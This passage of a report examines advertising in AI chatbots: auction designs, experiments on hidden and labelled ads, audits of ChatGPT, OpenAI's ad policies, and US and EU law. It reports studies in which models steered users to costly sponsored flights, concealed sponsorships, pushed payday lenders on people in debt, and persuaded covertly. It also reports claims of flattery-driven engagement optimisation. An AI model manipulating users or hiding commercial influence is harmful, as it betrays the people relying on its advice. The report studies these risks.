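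Advertisers bid on "genres", which are broad subjects such as airlines, hotels or electronics. An AI judge rates how well each genre fits each gap. The platform multiplies each of an advertiser's bids by the fit and adds up the results. In one example, a travel company puts half of its bid on airlines and half on hotels, and both fit a gap in some travel advice perfectly. An electronics shop bids 20, but its genre fits so poorly that the bid is worth only 5. The travel company wins the gap if its bids total more than 5, and it pays 5, the value of the electronics ad it displaced. This is a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part.

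Bidding by genre keeps conversations private because advertisers never see them, but genres are crude categories. An airline that sells cheap seats bids the same to appear beside advice on a business trip as beside advice on a family holiday.

The auction itself is fast, taking 1.25 seconds on a 2020 laptop with 100,000 advertisers and 100 gaps. That excludes the AI judge's time, and the judge can't start until there is text to rate. ChatGPT shows its reply as it writes, so it would have to hold the text back or insert ads into paragraphs the user was already reading.

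To test the judge, Xu and colleagues had 36 people in China rate 310 combinations of genre and gap. Scores from the best judges, built on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with the average human rating at about 0.66, while embedding comparisons reached 0.31 at most. GPT-5 agreed with the group better than 29 of the 36 people did. So a platform can use such a judge to estimate where an ad will seem least out of place. The study didn't measure revenue or whether people would have preferred the answer without the ad.

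*PILA* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the model that writes the answer unchanged. A second, smaller model rewrites the finished answer to include an ad and puts markers around the sponsored passage. PILA doesn't choose the ad or set a price, so a platform would need a separate auction for that. Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained the second model on about 25,000 examples written by Anthropic's Claude models, then attached it to seven commercial models, including versions of GPT and Gemini. Another Claude model scored the results from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence and the effectiveness of the ad. The average score rose by 17% with the smaller version of PILA and 18% with the larger one.

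Those gains are over answers in which the commercial model had written the ad in by itself. Both sides of the comparison contain advertising, so it doesn't show that an ad can be added without making the answer worse. In a more direct test, Zhang, Fu and colleagues varied how strongly PILA promotes the product. As they increased the promotion, the scores for relevance and coherence fell steadily, while the score for the ad rose at first and then fell. Beyond a certain point, stronger promotion was worse for both the reader and the advertiser. The experiment used only about ten questions for each kind of product and a single AI judge, so where that point lies is uncertain.

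In one worrying example from the paper, a user asks how traditional Chinese medicine explains a liver complaint, and the ad is for Liverite, a "detoxifier". The commercial model jumped clumsily from the explanation to the product. PILA instead added a passage claiming that Chinese and Western medicine agree on the liver's central role in energy and emotion, then moved smoothly into the ad. The judge gave this version much higher scores. But the added passage comes before the marker, so a reader who skipped the labelled part would still read a medical claim that was there only to lead into the ad.

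### Selling the next question

A platform can also sell influence over the conversation without changing any answer, as Perplexity did when it let brands sponsor suggested follow-up questions. In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) work out how an auction for these sponsorships might run. They wrote the paper at Google Research and Purdue University and state that it implies nothing about their employers' plans.

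In their example, a user asks about running shoes. A seller of trail shoes makes $50 on a sale, and a seller of road shoes for beginners makes $30. The user is equally likely to be a beginner or an experienced runner, and equally likely to run on trails or roads. The trail seller would sell to 90% of experienced trail runners and 30% of beginner trail runners, while the road seller would sell to 80% of beginner road runners and 40% of experienced road runners. Neither seller can sell to runners on the other surface.

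If the platform asks nothing, an ad for trail shoes is worth $15 on average and one for road shoes $9, so it shows the trail ad. If it first offers the suggestion "I am looking for trail running shoes", it learns from whether the user clicks if they run on trails or roads. Half the time it then shows a trail ad worth $30, and half the time a road ad worth $18, for an average of $24. The narrower suggestion "I am an experienced trail runner" averages $20.25, because a user who doesn't click could still be one of three kinds of runner.

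The user gets a more useful ad and the total value rises by $9, but the platform may lose revenue. Without the question, the trail seller pays the runner-up's $9 and keeps $6. After it, only one seller has any use for the ad space, so a second-price auction collects nothing and the sellers keep all $24. A single VCG auction covering both the question and the ad also collects nothing, because neither seller's presence leaves the other worse off. This is the cold cellar problem again, but here the platform creates it, at its own expense, by asking the question. Bhawalkar and colleagues aim to maximize total value, not revenue. A company that wanted revenue would need a minimum price or more sellers of each kind of shoe.

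Bhawalkar and colleagues' main result compares selling the question and the ad in one joint auction with selling them in two. In a joint auction, advertisers say once what a sale is worth to them, and the platform picks the question and the ad together. This encourages honest bids and produces the most value. Selling the question first and the ad afterwards is simpler, but an advertiser can't tell what a question is worth without knowing what its rivals will bid for the ad. They prove that the result of two auctions can be worse than that of the joint auction by an arbitrarily large factor. The work is theoretical and includes no tests on users.

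A sponsored question is milder than a sponsored sentence in one way, because the answer that follows can be entirely honest, but it can still change what the reader asks. Someone with a damp cellar who would have asked whether they need a dehumidifier at all may instead tap "What size of dehumidifier do I need?" According to Bhawalkar and colleagues, most popular search engines have policies against letting advertising revenue influence suggested searches. They cite one exception, a Google product that lets other websites consider revenue when suggesting searches on their own pages.

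### What stands in the way

Some of the designs are too expensive to run. Researchers who use MOSAIC have it write 20 candidate answers to each question. At 400 tokens each, those would cost about 1 cent even on the small model in the earlier price table. That is twice what the answer engine in the opening example earned per answer. Users also will not wait while a service writes and compares 20 replies. LLM-Auction and the auction per segment avoid both problems because the model writes only once.

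Invented claims are harder to get rid of. The author of an ordinary ad can check it before it runs, but the user is the first person to read a sentence that a model writes during a conversation. If a model invents a free fourth night at a hotel, the hotel must honour an offer it never made or disappoint a customer, and it isn't clear whether the hotel or the platform is responsible. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, but a service that writes a billion sponsored sentences and gets one in ten thousand wrong still makes 100,000 false claims. Only ads written in advance avoid the problem, but they lose the natural wording that made in-answer advertising attractive.

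It is unclear how to price advertising written into an answer because nobody has settled what the advertiser is buying. Paying per click leaves out readers who remember the name of a dehumidifier and buy it in a shop a week later. If advertisers pay per mention, the value depends on what the mention says. "The best choice for a cold cellar" is worth a good deal to the manufacturer, but "cheaper, but noisy" may do it harm. The manufacturer knows roughly what a sale is worth, but has no way to value a single token, the word or part of a word from which the answer is built.

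Labels work only if the advertising has a beginning and an end. If a platform mixed an ordinary model with the advertisers' models in a token auction, every word would carry a little commercial influence, so there would be no particular sentence to label. LLM-Auction prints product names in a fixed format that a platform could highlight. But a model that earns a higher score for selling dehumidifiers might also leave out the advice to open a window, and a label can't show that omission.

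All of this puts users' trust at risk, and the value of a mention depends on that trust. In April 2025 Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people about ads in chatbot replies. Two found them acceptable, 31 did not, and more than a third of the written comments raised trust or objectivity. The group was small, highly educated and Chinese, and people often dislike a new kind of advertising before they get used to it. Still, if a company sold the wording of a fifth of its answers, people would have reason to doubt the rest, including the answers that keep subscribers paying.

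### Whether any large product does this

There is no good evidence that any large answer engine had begun writing advertising into its answers by early December 2026. When Qiu and Mei reviewed the companies' documentation in May, it described ads as separate, labelled units, and OpenAI's newer formats also stay outside the reply. Models write lines to introduce ads on Copilot and ChatGPT, but those lines are part of the ad rather than the answer.

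What is known about whether payments influence AI answers comes mostly from the companies' own statements. An outsider who read one ChatGPT answer about dehumidifiers could not tell whether a payment had influenced it. Finding out would take thousands of answers to similar questions and a record of who was advertising at the time.

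## Whether advertising changes what the answers say

Researchers can't tell from a single answer whether advertising shaped it, so they have built chatbots that advertise, told models about a sponsor to see what they recommend, and collected thousands of live answers. Advertising could influence answers in three ways, and what these tests can show depends on which one is involved.

An advertiser could pay for a mention in the answers. If Alder, the imaginary maker of dehumidifiers, did this for questions about damp cellars, the answers would name it more often during its campaign and less often afterward. An outsider could look for this by asking the same questions many times with the campaign on and off. A contract or price list for such mentions would settle the matter faster.

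The company could also train or instruct its model to increase revenue. An operator can give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user types anything, and could use them to tell it to favour partner shops. Training could reward answers that keep people chatting or lead them to buy. Neither method requires a particular advertiser. The reply about the cellar might recommend a machine more often and an open window less often, even after Alder's campaign ended. The signs would be a leaked system prompt, internal documents about what the training rewarded, or successive versions of a model that recommend more products for the same questions. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the further possibility that a model leans towards the views of the company's owners without anybody paying.

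A company could also keep every answer honest but choose which questions get which kind of answer. Google decides which searches show an AI Overview, and a chatbot company decides which questions get two sentences from a cheap model and which get a long product comparison. If advertising influenced these choices, the kind of answer would tend to vary with the price advertisers pay to appear beside the question. Outsiders would find it hard to show that advertising was the cause, because someone shopping for a dehumidifier needs a different answer from someone asking why condensation forms on walls.

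### Ads that readers take for advice

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of whether people notice ads in a chatbot's text. The researchers built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and recruited 179 Americans to use it for about half an hour, on tasks such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter. One group got ordinary replies, a second got replies with products worked into them, and a third got the same kind of replies as the second, with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. The researchers did not mention advertising until the end.

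In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Even with the link, 49% noticed no ads, and only a handful clicked it. People rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads. The label lowered their trust, and many called the ads manipulative and intrusive once they knew about them.

Each combination of model and ad type had about 30 people, so small differences in the ratings could be chance. The conversations had nearly eight ads each, far more than a real service would risk, which makes people's failure to notice them more striking. The model's abilities declined only slightly. Its score on a coding test fell from 30.8% to 28.2%, and it did about as well as before on four of six tests. But an AI judge gave the advertising version's conversations lower scores in every category, even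 though people had liked its replies.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people chose instead of what they thought. In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books picked a book from a real catalogue and could keep it afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

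| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

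The detection score is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

Position alone had little effect, and the difference between the first two rows could be chance. Most of the effect came from the model's wording. This is mildly reassuring about ChatGPT's current ads, which appear in a card below the reply, but worrying about any that move into the reply. It is also worrying that labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by less than six points, a drop that could also be chance. People can see from a label that somebody paid, but they still see the model's reasons for choosing the book.

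The chatbot that hid the intent sold much less than the open one, but it still led nearly twice as many people to sponsored books as the search page did.

Each person could swap the book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. People mostly did not regret their choices. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5% of people in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the money. But sponsorship was assigned at random, so the promoted books were on average as good as the others. Choosing a free e-book is also a small decision, and someone spending $200 on a dehumidifier may compare prices first.

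Covert influence looks much weaker in another setting. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of opinion), compared with 0.36 after a single conversation that argued the case openly.

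A hint about basic income in an unrelated conversation is unlikely to reach someone who is about to make a decision on the subject. Salvi and colleagues' readers had asked for a recommendation and made their choice minutes later, much like someone asking which dehumidifier to buy. The political result is therefore a reason to worry less about brands slipped into unrelated chats, but it is weak evidence about product advice.

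### Where readers would put the ad

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed people versions of an answer that differed only in where the ad stood. They took 258 conversations, each with an answer and a matching ad of about 25 words, and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two versions at a time on six points, including how useful the answer remained, which ad they would rather click and which version they preferred overall. They did this once with the ads marked as sponsored and once with the ads unmarked, which produced 18,576 judgments.

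The researchers turned the overall preferences into scores that add up to one, so a position that people neither favoured nor disliked would score 0.25:

| Position of the ad | Unlabelled | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

When the ad had no label, people liked it best near the end of the text, where it reads as part of the answer. When it was labeled, they preferred it after the answer, where ChatGPT puts its card. With or without a label, they said they would be most likely to click it after the answer. This evidence gives a company that labels its ads honestly little reason to move them into the text. However, people were only reporting what they would do, and the ads were ready-made rather than personal recommendations.

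Every version contained an ad and the same underlying answer, so the experiment can't show whether people would prefer no ad or whether advertising biases answers. It does bear on how far to trust tests of biased answers, many of which use an AI model as the judge. Ai and colleagues gave the same comparisons to eight leading AI models, and even the most consistent model contradicted itself about a quarter of the time when they swapped the order of the two versions.

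### Models that know about a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant and a system prompt suggesting that they give priority to certain airlines, which would earn the company a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model could offer a cheap one or a sponsor's flight at nearly twice the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in every trial, so a model's bias toward a famous airline could not explain the results.

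Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In other trials, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers recorded whether models that mentioned the sponsor's flight disclosed the sponsorship. They also instructed a model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, then had a user in serious money trouble ask it for advice. Payday lenders make short-term, very expensive loans.

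| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship of an alternative it raised | Suggested the payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 1% at most |

No model did best on everything. Claude 4.5 Opus resisted the sponsor most often but almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any reply. The models instead steered people by what they mentioned and praised.

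The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 49% of those who seemed poorer. When the researchers told the models to consider only the customer, most became more honest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time.

The models were partly just doing as the operator asked, though the prompt left the choice to them. The experiment can't show that any company writes such a prompt, but it does show that a company would need only a few sentences and no new training to get these results. The 23 models tested are also older than those now in use, and they don't include GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for ChatGPT's free users.

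*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The ten downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 45% of trials, down from the roughly 71% implied by the original results. The drop may be because OpenAI changed the model in between. The payday loan result held up almost completely, with the two OpenAI models promoting a lender in all 200 trials and the other ten in 958 of 1,000.

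In their first attempt to repeat the study, Maier and colleagues limited the AI judge to replies that were too short, and it marked only 4.7% of answers as favouring the sponsor, when the true figure was probably around 65%. Another small choice made models appear to hide their sponsors 3% of the time instead of about 96%. The exact percentages in this kind of research therefore deserve less confidence than the broad pattern, which two teams have now found with largely different models.

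Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. If the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten models recommended the sponsor 1.0% of the time, and the two from OpenAI never did. When the two prices are side by side, there is no reason to recommend the expensive flight. But the user has to think to ask for the table, and it can only include products the system has shown the model. It also doesn't help the borrower, who needs to be told that using any of the lenders is a bad idea.

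An ad can influence a model that has no instructions to sell anything. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by doctors. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. ChatGPT's ad system is separate from the model that writes the reply, which should prevent this as long as the model never reads the ad. But answer engines also read web pages, many of which carry ads.

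### What live answers reveal

The largest check of whether ads change a real service's answers comes from SE Ranking, a company that sells software for tracking AI answers. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) describes how the company put 50,006 shopping-related questions to ChatGPT on one day in July and recorded each answer, its sources and any ad. Ads appeared under 12,974 answers. Of those, 3.63% listed the advertiser's website among their sources and 4.44% mentioned the brand.

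Even if advertisers had paid for every mention in these figures, they would have influenced fewer than one answer in twenty this way. The true number could easily be zero, since some popular products belong in the answer anyway. SE Ranking had no ad-free answers for comparison, so it couldn't tell paid mentions from those that would have appeared regardless. The figures also don't count answers that mention an advertiser without showing its ad below, or answers that leave out a cheaper rival.

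SE Ranking found the advertiser among the sources in AI Mode 11.53% of the time, about three times as often as in ChatGPT. The difference could mean that advertising affects Google's answers more, or that Google chooses ads to fit the answers. Google matches some ads to the text of its AI Overviews, and if it does the same in AI Mode, an ad may appear because the answer had already mentioned the brand.

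Counts of how often advertisers appear in answers are hard to interpret because models can favor well-known brands without any payment. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products with identical specifications, and the models picked the well-known brands every time. The advantage vanished once a rival's rating was a tenth of a star higher. Because big brands also buy many ads (Booking.com had 63% of the travel ads in SE Ranking's data), advertisers will tend to appear in answers more often than other firms even on a service where ads don't influence the answers. Sellers can also influence a model without paying the platform. In Chu and Hou's tests, authoritative marketing language, including invented clinical evidence, helped a product as much as a rating increase of up to 0.17 stars.

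A fair audit would put the same questions to accounts that differ only in whether they get ads, or follow one advertiser while it switches its campaign on and off at random. It would need many answers. A common rule for comparing two percentages is

answers needed in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is roughly how often the brand appears and d is the smallest difference the audit should be able to detect. It gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. To detect a rise from 4.4% to 5.4%, an auditor needs about 7,500 answers with ads and 7,500 without. Halving the difference to half a point takes almost four times as many. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, point out that AI answers change from one request to the next, adapt to the user and lack a clear origin. All of this adds noise, so a real audit would need more answers still.

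Nobody seems to have published an audit of whether advertising changes the answers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses the main academic audit, which examines who sees the ads. The researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing different sorts of people, and the lower-income ones were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The same method could compare answers if the researchers gave pairs of accounts identical histories and switched ads off in one of each pair.

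Seer Interactive's *chatgpt changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads* claims to have found advertising's influence on ChatGPT's answers. The marketing agency reviewed 206,412 answers it had tracked for 43 brands and found that brand mentions and sources began to shift in early December 2025, before OpenAI announced ads on 16 January. It called this a "smoking gun". But 46 days before the announcement was 1 December, when Altman declared a code red to improve ChatGPT. Hurried changes to the product would also change its answers, so the timing alone can't show that OpenAI was preparing for advertising.

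SE Ranking's data fit less well with another of OpenAI's promises. In February, the company wrote that during its test, ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. In July, ads appeared under 28.69% of SE Ranking's healthcare questions in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in AI Mode. All these questions were commercial, so OpenAI may have treated many of them as shopping, and it had said it would expand as its safeguards matured. Still, the July figures give reason to ask, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had, how a model could reliably tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive.

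### What a measure of trust can detect

OpenAI reported in March, about six weeks after the first ads appeared, that they had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. If it compared people who saw ads with a randomly chosen group who did not, this is good evidence that a labelled card under the reply does not make people suspicious. LLMAdBench also supports this, since people who saw labelled ads preferred them under the reply.

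The March figure is not evidence about the content of the answers, because the experiments suggest that people seldom notice when the text has been influenced. Tang and colleagues' participants rated replies with hidden ads higher than replies without ads. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, people were more satisfied with every chatbot, including the one that secretly steered them, than with the search page. If OpenAI had put unlabeled paid recommendations into ChatGPT's answers, its trust scores might have stayed level or risen, and they would probably have fallen only after somebody exposed the practice.

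### Influence without a paying advertiser

OpenAI has a strong reply to the charge that it sells mentions in its answers. The system that picks the ads does not write the answers. Secret sales would be hard to hide, because advertisers would have to know what they were buying, and more than 100,000 of them have run campaigns. SE Ranking's low count of advertisers in answers is consistent with OpenAI not selling mentions. Selling them would also be foolish, because ads bring in about 6% of OpenAI's revenue and the rest depends on subscribers and businesses who can move to a rival. A leak could cost the company far more than the mentions had earned.

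The same reply is much weaker against influence through training or through the choice of answer. Suppose OpenAI tests two new versions of its model on ordinary users. When people ask about damp cellars, one usually suggests opening a window in dry weather and the other usually lists three dehumidifiers. Both answers are defensible, and users like them equally. The ad system, working separately as promised, finds a suitable ad for 15% of the first version's answers and 18% of the second's, because the second mentions more things to buy. If each of those answers carries one ad, at $25 per thousand ads shown, OpenAI earns $3.75 per thousand answers with the first version and $4.50 with the second.

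If half of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages came from people who see ads, the difference in revenue between the two versions would be about $340 million a year. If whoever chooses between them considers revenue, even as a tie-breaker, they will pick the second, and a few dozen decisions like this could make the model quick to suggest purchases. This could happen without any advertiser paying for a mention, and with the two systems kept separate throughout.

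Optimising for engagement could have a similar effect even if nobody looks at revenue. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful, but it has to measure helpfulness somehow. If it counts how often people continue the conversation, a reply that ends by offering to compare models will score higher than one that settles the question, and a longer conversation has room for more ads. There is no evidence that OpenAI chooses its models this way. Google's 2019 emails do show that a revenue target can reach people who work on a separate product, in that case the Chrome team.

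The fear of losing users also does little to prevent a gradual drift. It deters a company from doing something that a single document could expose, and a gradual drift might leave no such document. Users would have no earlier version to compare with, and the staff involved might believe they had only ever picked the better model.

Outside audits would also struggle to detect this drift. If free users and subscribers get the same model, comparing accounts with and without ads would show no difference. Counting advertisers' names would miss the drift too, because the model would be favouring purchases in general. An auditor would have to ask each new version the same questions for years, record how often it recommended buying something, and then allow for the possibility that better models give more specific advice. OpenAI could run a cleaner test by developing one version of its model without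 revenue or engagement figures and comparing its answers with those of the version it released.

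## What limits the advertising: labels, law, rivals and paid plans

Outsiders would find it hard to prove that revenue had gradually shaped ChatGPT's answers, so for now users depend heavily on OpenAI's word. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles:

- Mission alignment: advertising should serve the aim of making AI available to more people.
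- Answer independence: ads do not influence the answers, and OpenAI always labels them and keeps them separate.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation, clear their ad data and always have some way to avoid ads.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

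OpenAI's bans on ads near sensitive topics and in the accounts of under-18s are not among the five. OpenAI introduced both with the words "During our test", and has since rewritten the sensitive-topics ban.

### How the rules have changed

In a January post, OpenAI ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). Its help page now rules out ads near "personal health" rather than "health", and no longer mentions regulated topics. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) found in August that OpenAI had updated its February launch post three times without changing the old wording.

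The April change probably explains why SE Ranking saw ads under more than a quarter of its healthcare questions in July. As Search Engine Journal cautions, the finding does not show that OpenAI broke its current rules, which protect personal health conversations.

Under those rules, someone who asks which dehumidifier helps with mould can see an ad. They should not see one if they add that the mould has put their child in hospital, because OpenAI excludes conversations about a family member's sensitive health condition, as well as grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship. The protection depends on software that detects hardship from what a person writes. OpenAI accepts ads for personal loans from approved American lenders, so someone who is behind on rent may see one if they ask about loans without mentioning the unpaid rent.

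The rule on minors also applies only to accounts, so it doesn't cover a fourteen-year-old who has not logged in. OpenAI addresses this by requiring ads for logged-out users to suit all ages.

OpenAI revised its advertising policies seven times between March and November 2026. On 12 August Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI did not accept ads for legal services, but OpenAI began accepting them before the month ended. In September OpenAI gave itself the right to refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. That month *ChatGPT запретили рекламировать конкурентов* (2026), an article on the Russian marketing news site Sostav, reported that OpenAI had told other AI services that rivals could not advertise in ChatGPT.

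The five principles have changed less. Their wording is almost the same, and OpenAI has added a free option without ads to the principle on choice.

### What a promise is worth

OpenAI could sell mentions in answers without breaking its promises by first changing its principle on answer independence, and a user who disliked this could only leave. Some of its principles are also too vague to enforce. For example, nobody outside the company could show that it had put revenue ahead of trust in a particular decision.

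While a company's promise about advertising stands, however, American law gives it some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that says one thing and does another. In 2020 it reached a $350,000 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and sold places in rankings it described as objective. If OpenAI secretly sold recommendations while promising that ads do not influence answers, it would run the same legal risk, and its advertisers could testify about the sales. The risk is much smaller if the company merely prefers a model that recommends more products, because it has not sold any recommendations.

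To be binding, OpenAI's promise of answer independence would have to hold even if the company changed its mind. OpenAI could write the promise into its contract with users, with a penalty for breaking it, and let an independent auditor examine how it chooses between versions of its model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes that regulators require regular audits, strictly separate the teams that optimise ads from those that shape the model's behaviour, and ban paid influence over replies. Of these measures, separating the teams would do the most to prevent gradual drift, provided that the people choosing the model never see how much ad revenue each version earns.

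### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, where she worked on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned in the week the ads began and explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She doesn't think advertising is immoral, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, because the company was building a business that gave it strong reasons to override its own rules.

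Her example is Facebook, which promised early on that users would control their data and vote on changes to its policies. In the last such vote, in December 2012, most participants chose to keep the voting system. But the result was binding only if 30% of Facebook's billion users took part, and about 670,000 did, so the company abolished the system without breaking its own rules.

Hitzig also cites reports that OpenAI already optimised for the number of daily ChatGPT users, probably by making the model more flattering. This would not break the fifth principle as written, because the principle covers only time spent, and a company can try to bring people back every day without trying to lengthen each visit.

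Hitzig rejects the idea that OpenAI must choose between running ads and serving only the rich, and offers three alternatives. One is a surcharge on businesses that use AI in place of paid labour, which would fund everyone else's access. OpenAI expects revenue of about $36 billion in 2026, more than half of it from businesses. A surcharge of at most 5% would replace the $900 million or so that ads might bring in this year, while covering the free tier's full estimated cost of $4.8 billion would take up to 27%. The smaller surcharge looks affordable, but business customers could still avoid it by moving to a rival. Hitzig's precedents, such as the fund through which American telecoms companies subsidise rural phone service, work because the government makes every company pay.

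Her second proposal would keep the ads but give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding power over which conversational data the company may use for advertising, what counts as a material change of policy, and what the company tells users. Such a board could have examined the April change before it took effect. It would need wider powers to deal with drift in the answers, because the company can choose a more sales-friendly model without using anyone's data in a new way.

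The third is to place users' data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to those users. Hitzig points to MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health records. This could keep past chats out of advertising, but it would do less about the conversation in progress, which ChatGPT has to read to reply. SiliconANGLE (2026) called this proposal "perhaps wishful thinking".

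### American disclosure law

US law on search ads rests on a general ban on deceptive business practices, and the FTC's staff have twice explained how it applies. In June 2002, after a complaint from the campaign group Commercial Alert, they wrote to search companies asking them to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones with clear and conspicuous labels, and to disclose when websites had paid to be included at all. In June 2013 they wrote to two dozen search companies because the labels had become harder to notice. They recommended prominent shading, a clear border or both, with an explicit text label large enough to see, and said a voice assistant should say aloud which results are ads.

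These letters are staff advice, which companies can ignore for a long time, as Google did when it kept making its ad labels fainter after 2013.

ChatGPT's labelled card under the reply seems to comply with the letters. An unlabelled paid recommendation would clearly go against them, whatever the technology. In May 2023 an FTC staff attorney wrote in a blog post on AI that people should know when a reply steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship.

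In January 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and several other AI companies with questions about advertising in chatbots, but his letter does not require them to change anything. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that a California law, SB-942, could be a foundation for new rules. That law deals with whether a machine made an image, video or sound recording, and it doesn't cover text or who paid for the content.

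### European rules

European law is more specific. Since May 2022, EU consumer law has banned undisclosed paid ranking in all circumstances, so a regulator does not have to prove that anybody was misled. A company that answers a consumer's search must clearly disclose any ads and any payment for a higher place, including indirect payment such as a seller agreeing to a higher commission. The law defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them. If a chatbot named Alder's dehumidifier first because Alder paid, the company running it would therefore have difficulty arguing that a paragraph is not a ranking.

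The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires online platforms to show, for each ad, that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it and the main reasons the user is seeing it. It also bans ads that profile minors or use sensitive data such as health. But the law was written with social networks and marketplaces in mind, and it defines a platform as a service that stores users' material and spreads it to the public. A private reply to one person doesn't fit that definition well. Tech Report's *ChatGPT's Move Into Advertising Raises New Concerns For AI Regulation* also describes gaps here and suggests that governments may need new rules.

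The EU's Digital Services Act places heavier duties on search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including keeping a public archive of their ads. OpenAI reported about 120 million EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, but the duties start only after the European Commission formally designates a service. The archive would help auditors, who need to know who was advertising and when, but it would list only what the company had sold as an ad.

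Privacy law seems to have changed the product most. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) put the European launch in the last week of August. According to OpenAI's help page, personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. OpenAI doesn't give a reason there, but the likeliest one is European data protection rules, which generally require consent for such profiling. Users in those countries should therefore see ads that match the current conversation, while users in the United States may see ads that also draw on earlier ones.

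### Where the rules don't fit a written answer

Disclosure rules are written for ads that are separate from the surrounding text, as a paid link is, and a token auction would leave no particular sentence to label. The rules also apply only when somebody has paid. If OpenAI's model came to recommend dehumidifiers more often because a more sales-friendly version earned more from the ads beneath its answers, no dehumidifier maker would have paid for those recommendations. The European ban would not apply, because it covers payment for a higher place and there would be no such payment to disclose.

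Clear labels may not protect people much. In experiments by Salvi and colleagues, labels barely reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book. A company could therefore follow every disclosure rule and still have a chatbot that persuades people to choose sponsored products.

OpenAI's ad policies forbid ads that imitate the "appearance, functionality, or voice of ChatGPT" in a way that could make people think they are part of the product. Its Sponsored Agents will test that rule, because a sponsored agent is a conversation inside ChatGPT.

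The EU's AI Act could cover some of these cases. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Steering someone into an unsuitable loan might meet that test, but persuading them to buy a dehumidifier they don't need wouldn't.

### Rivals without ads

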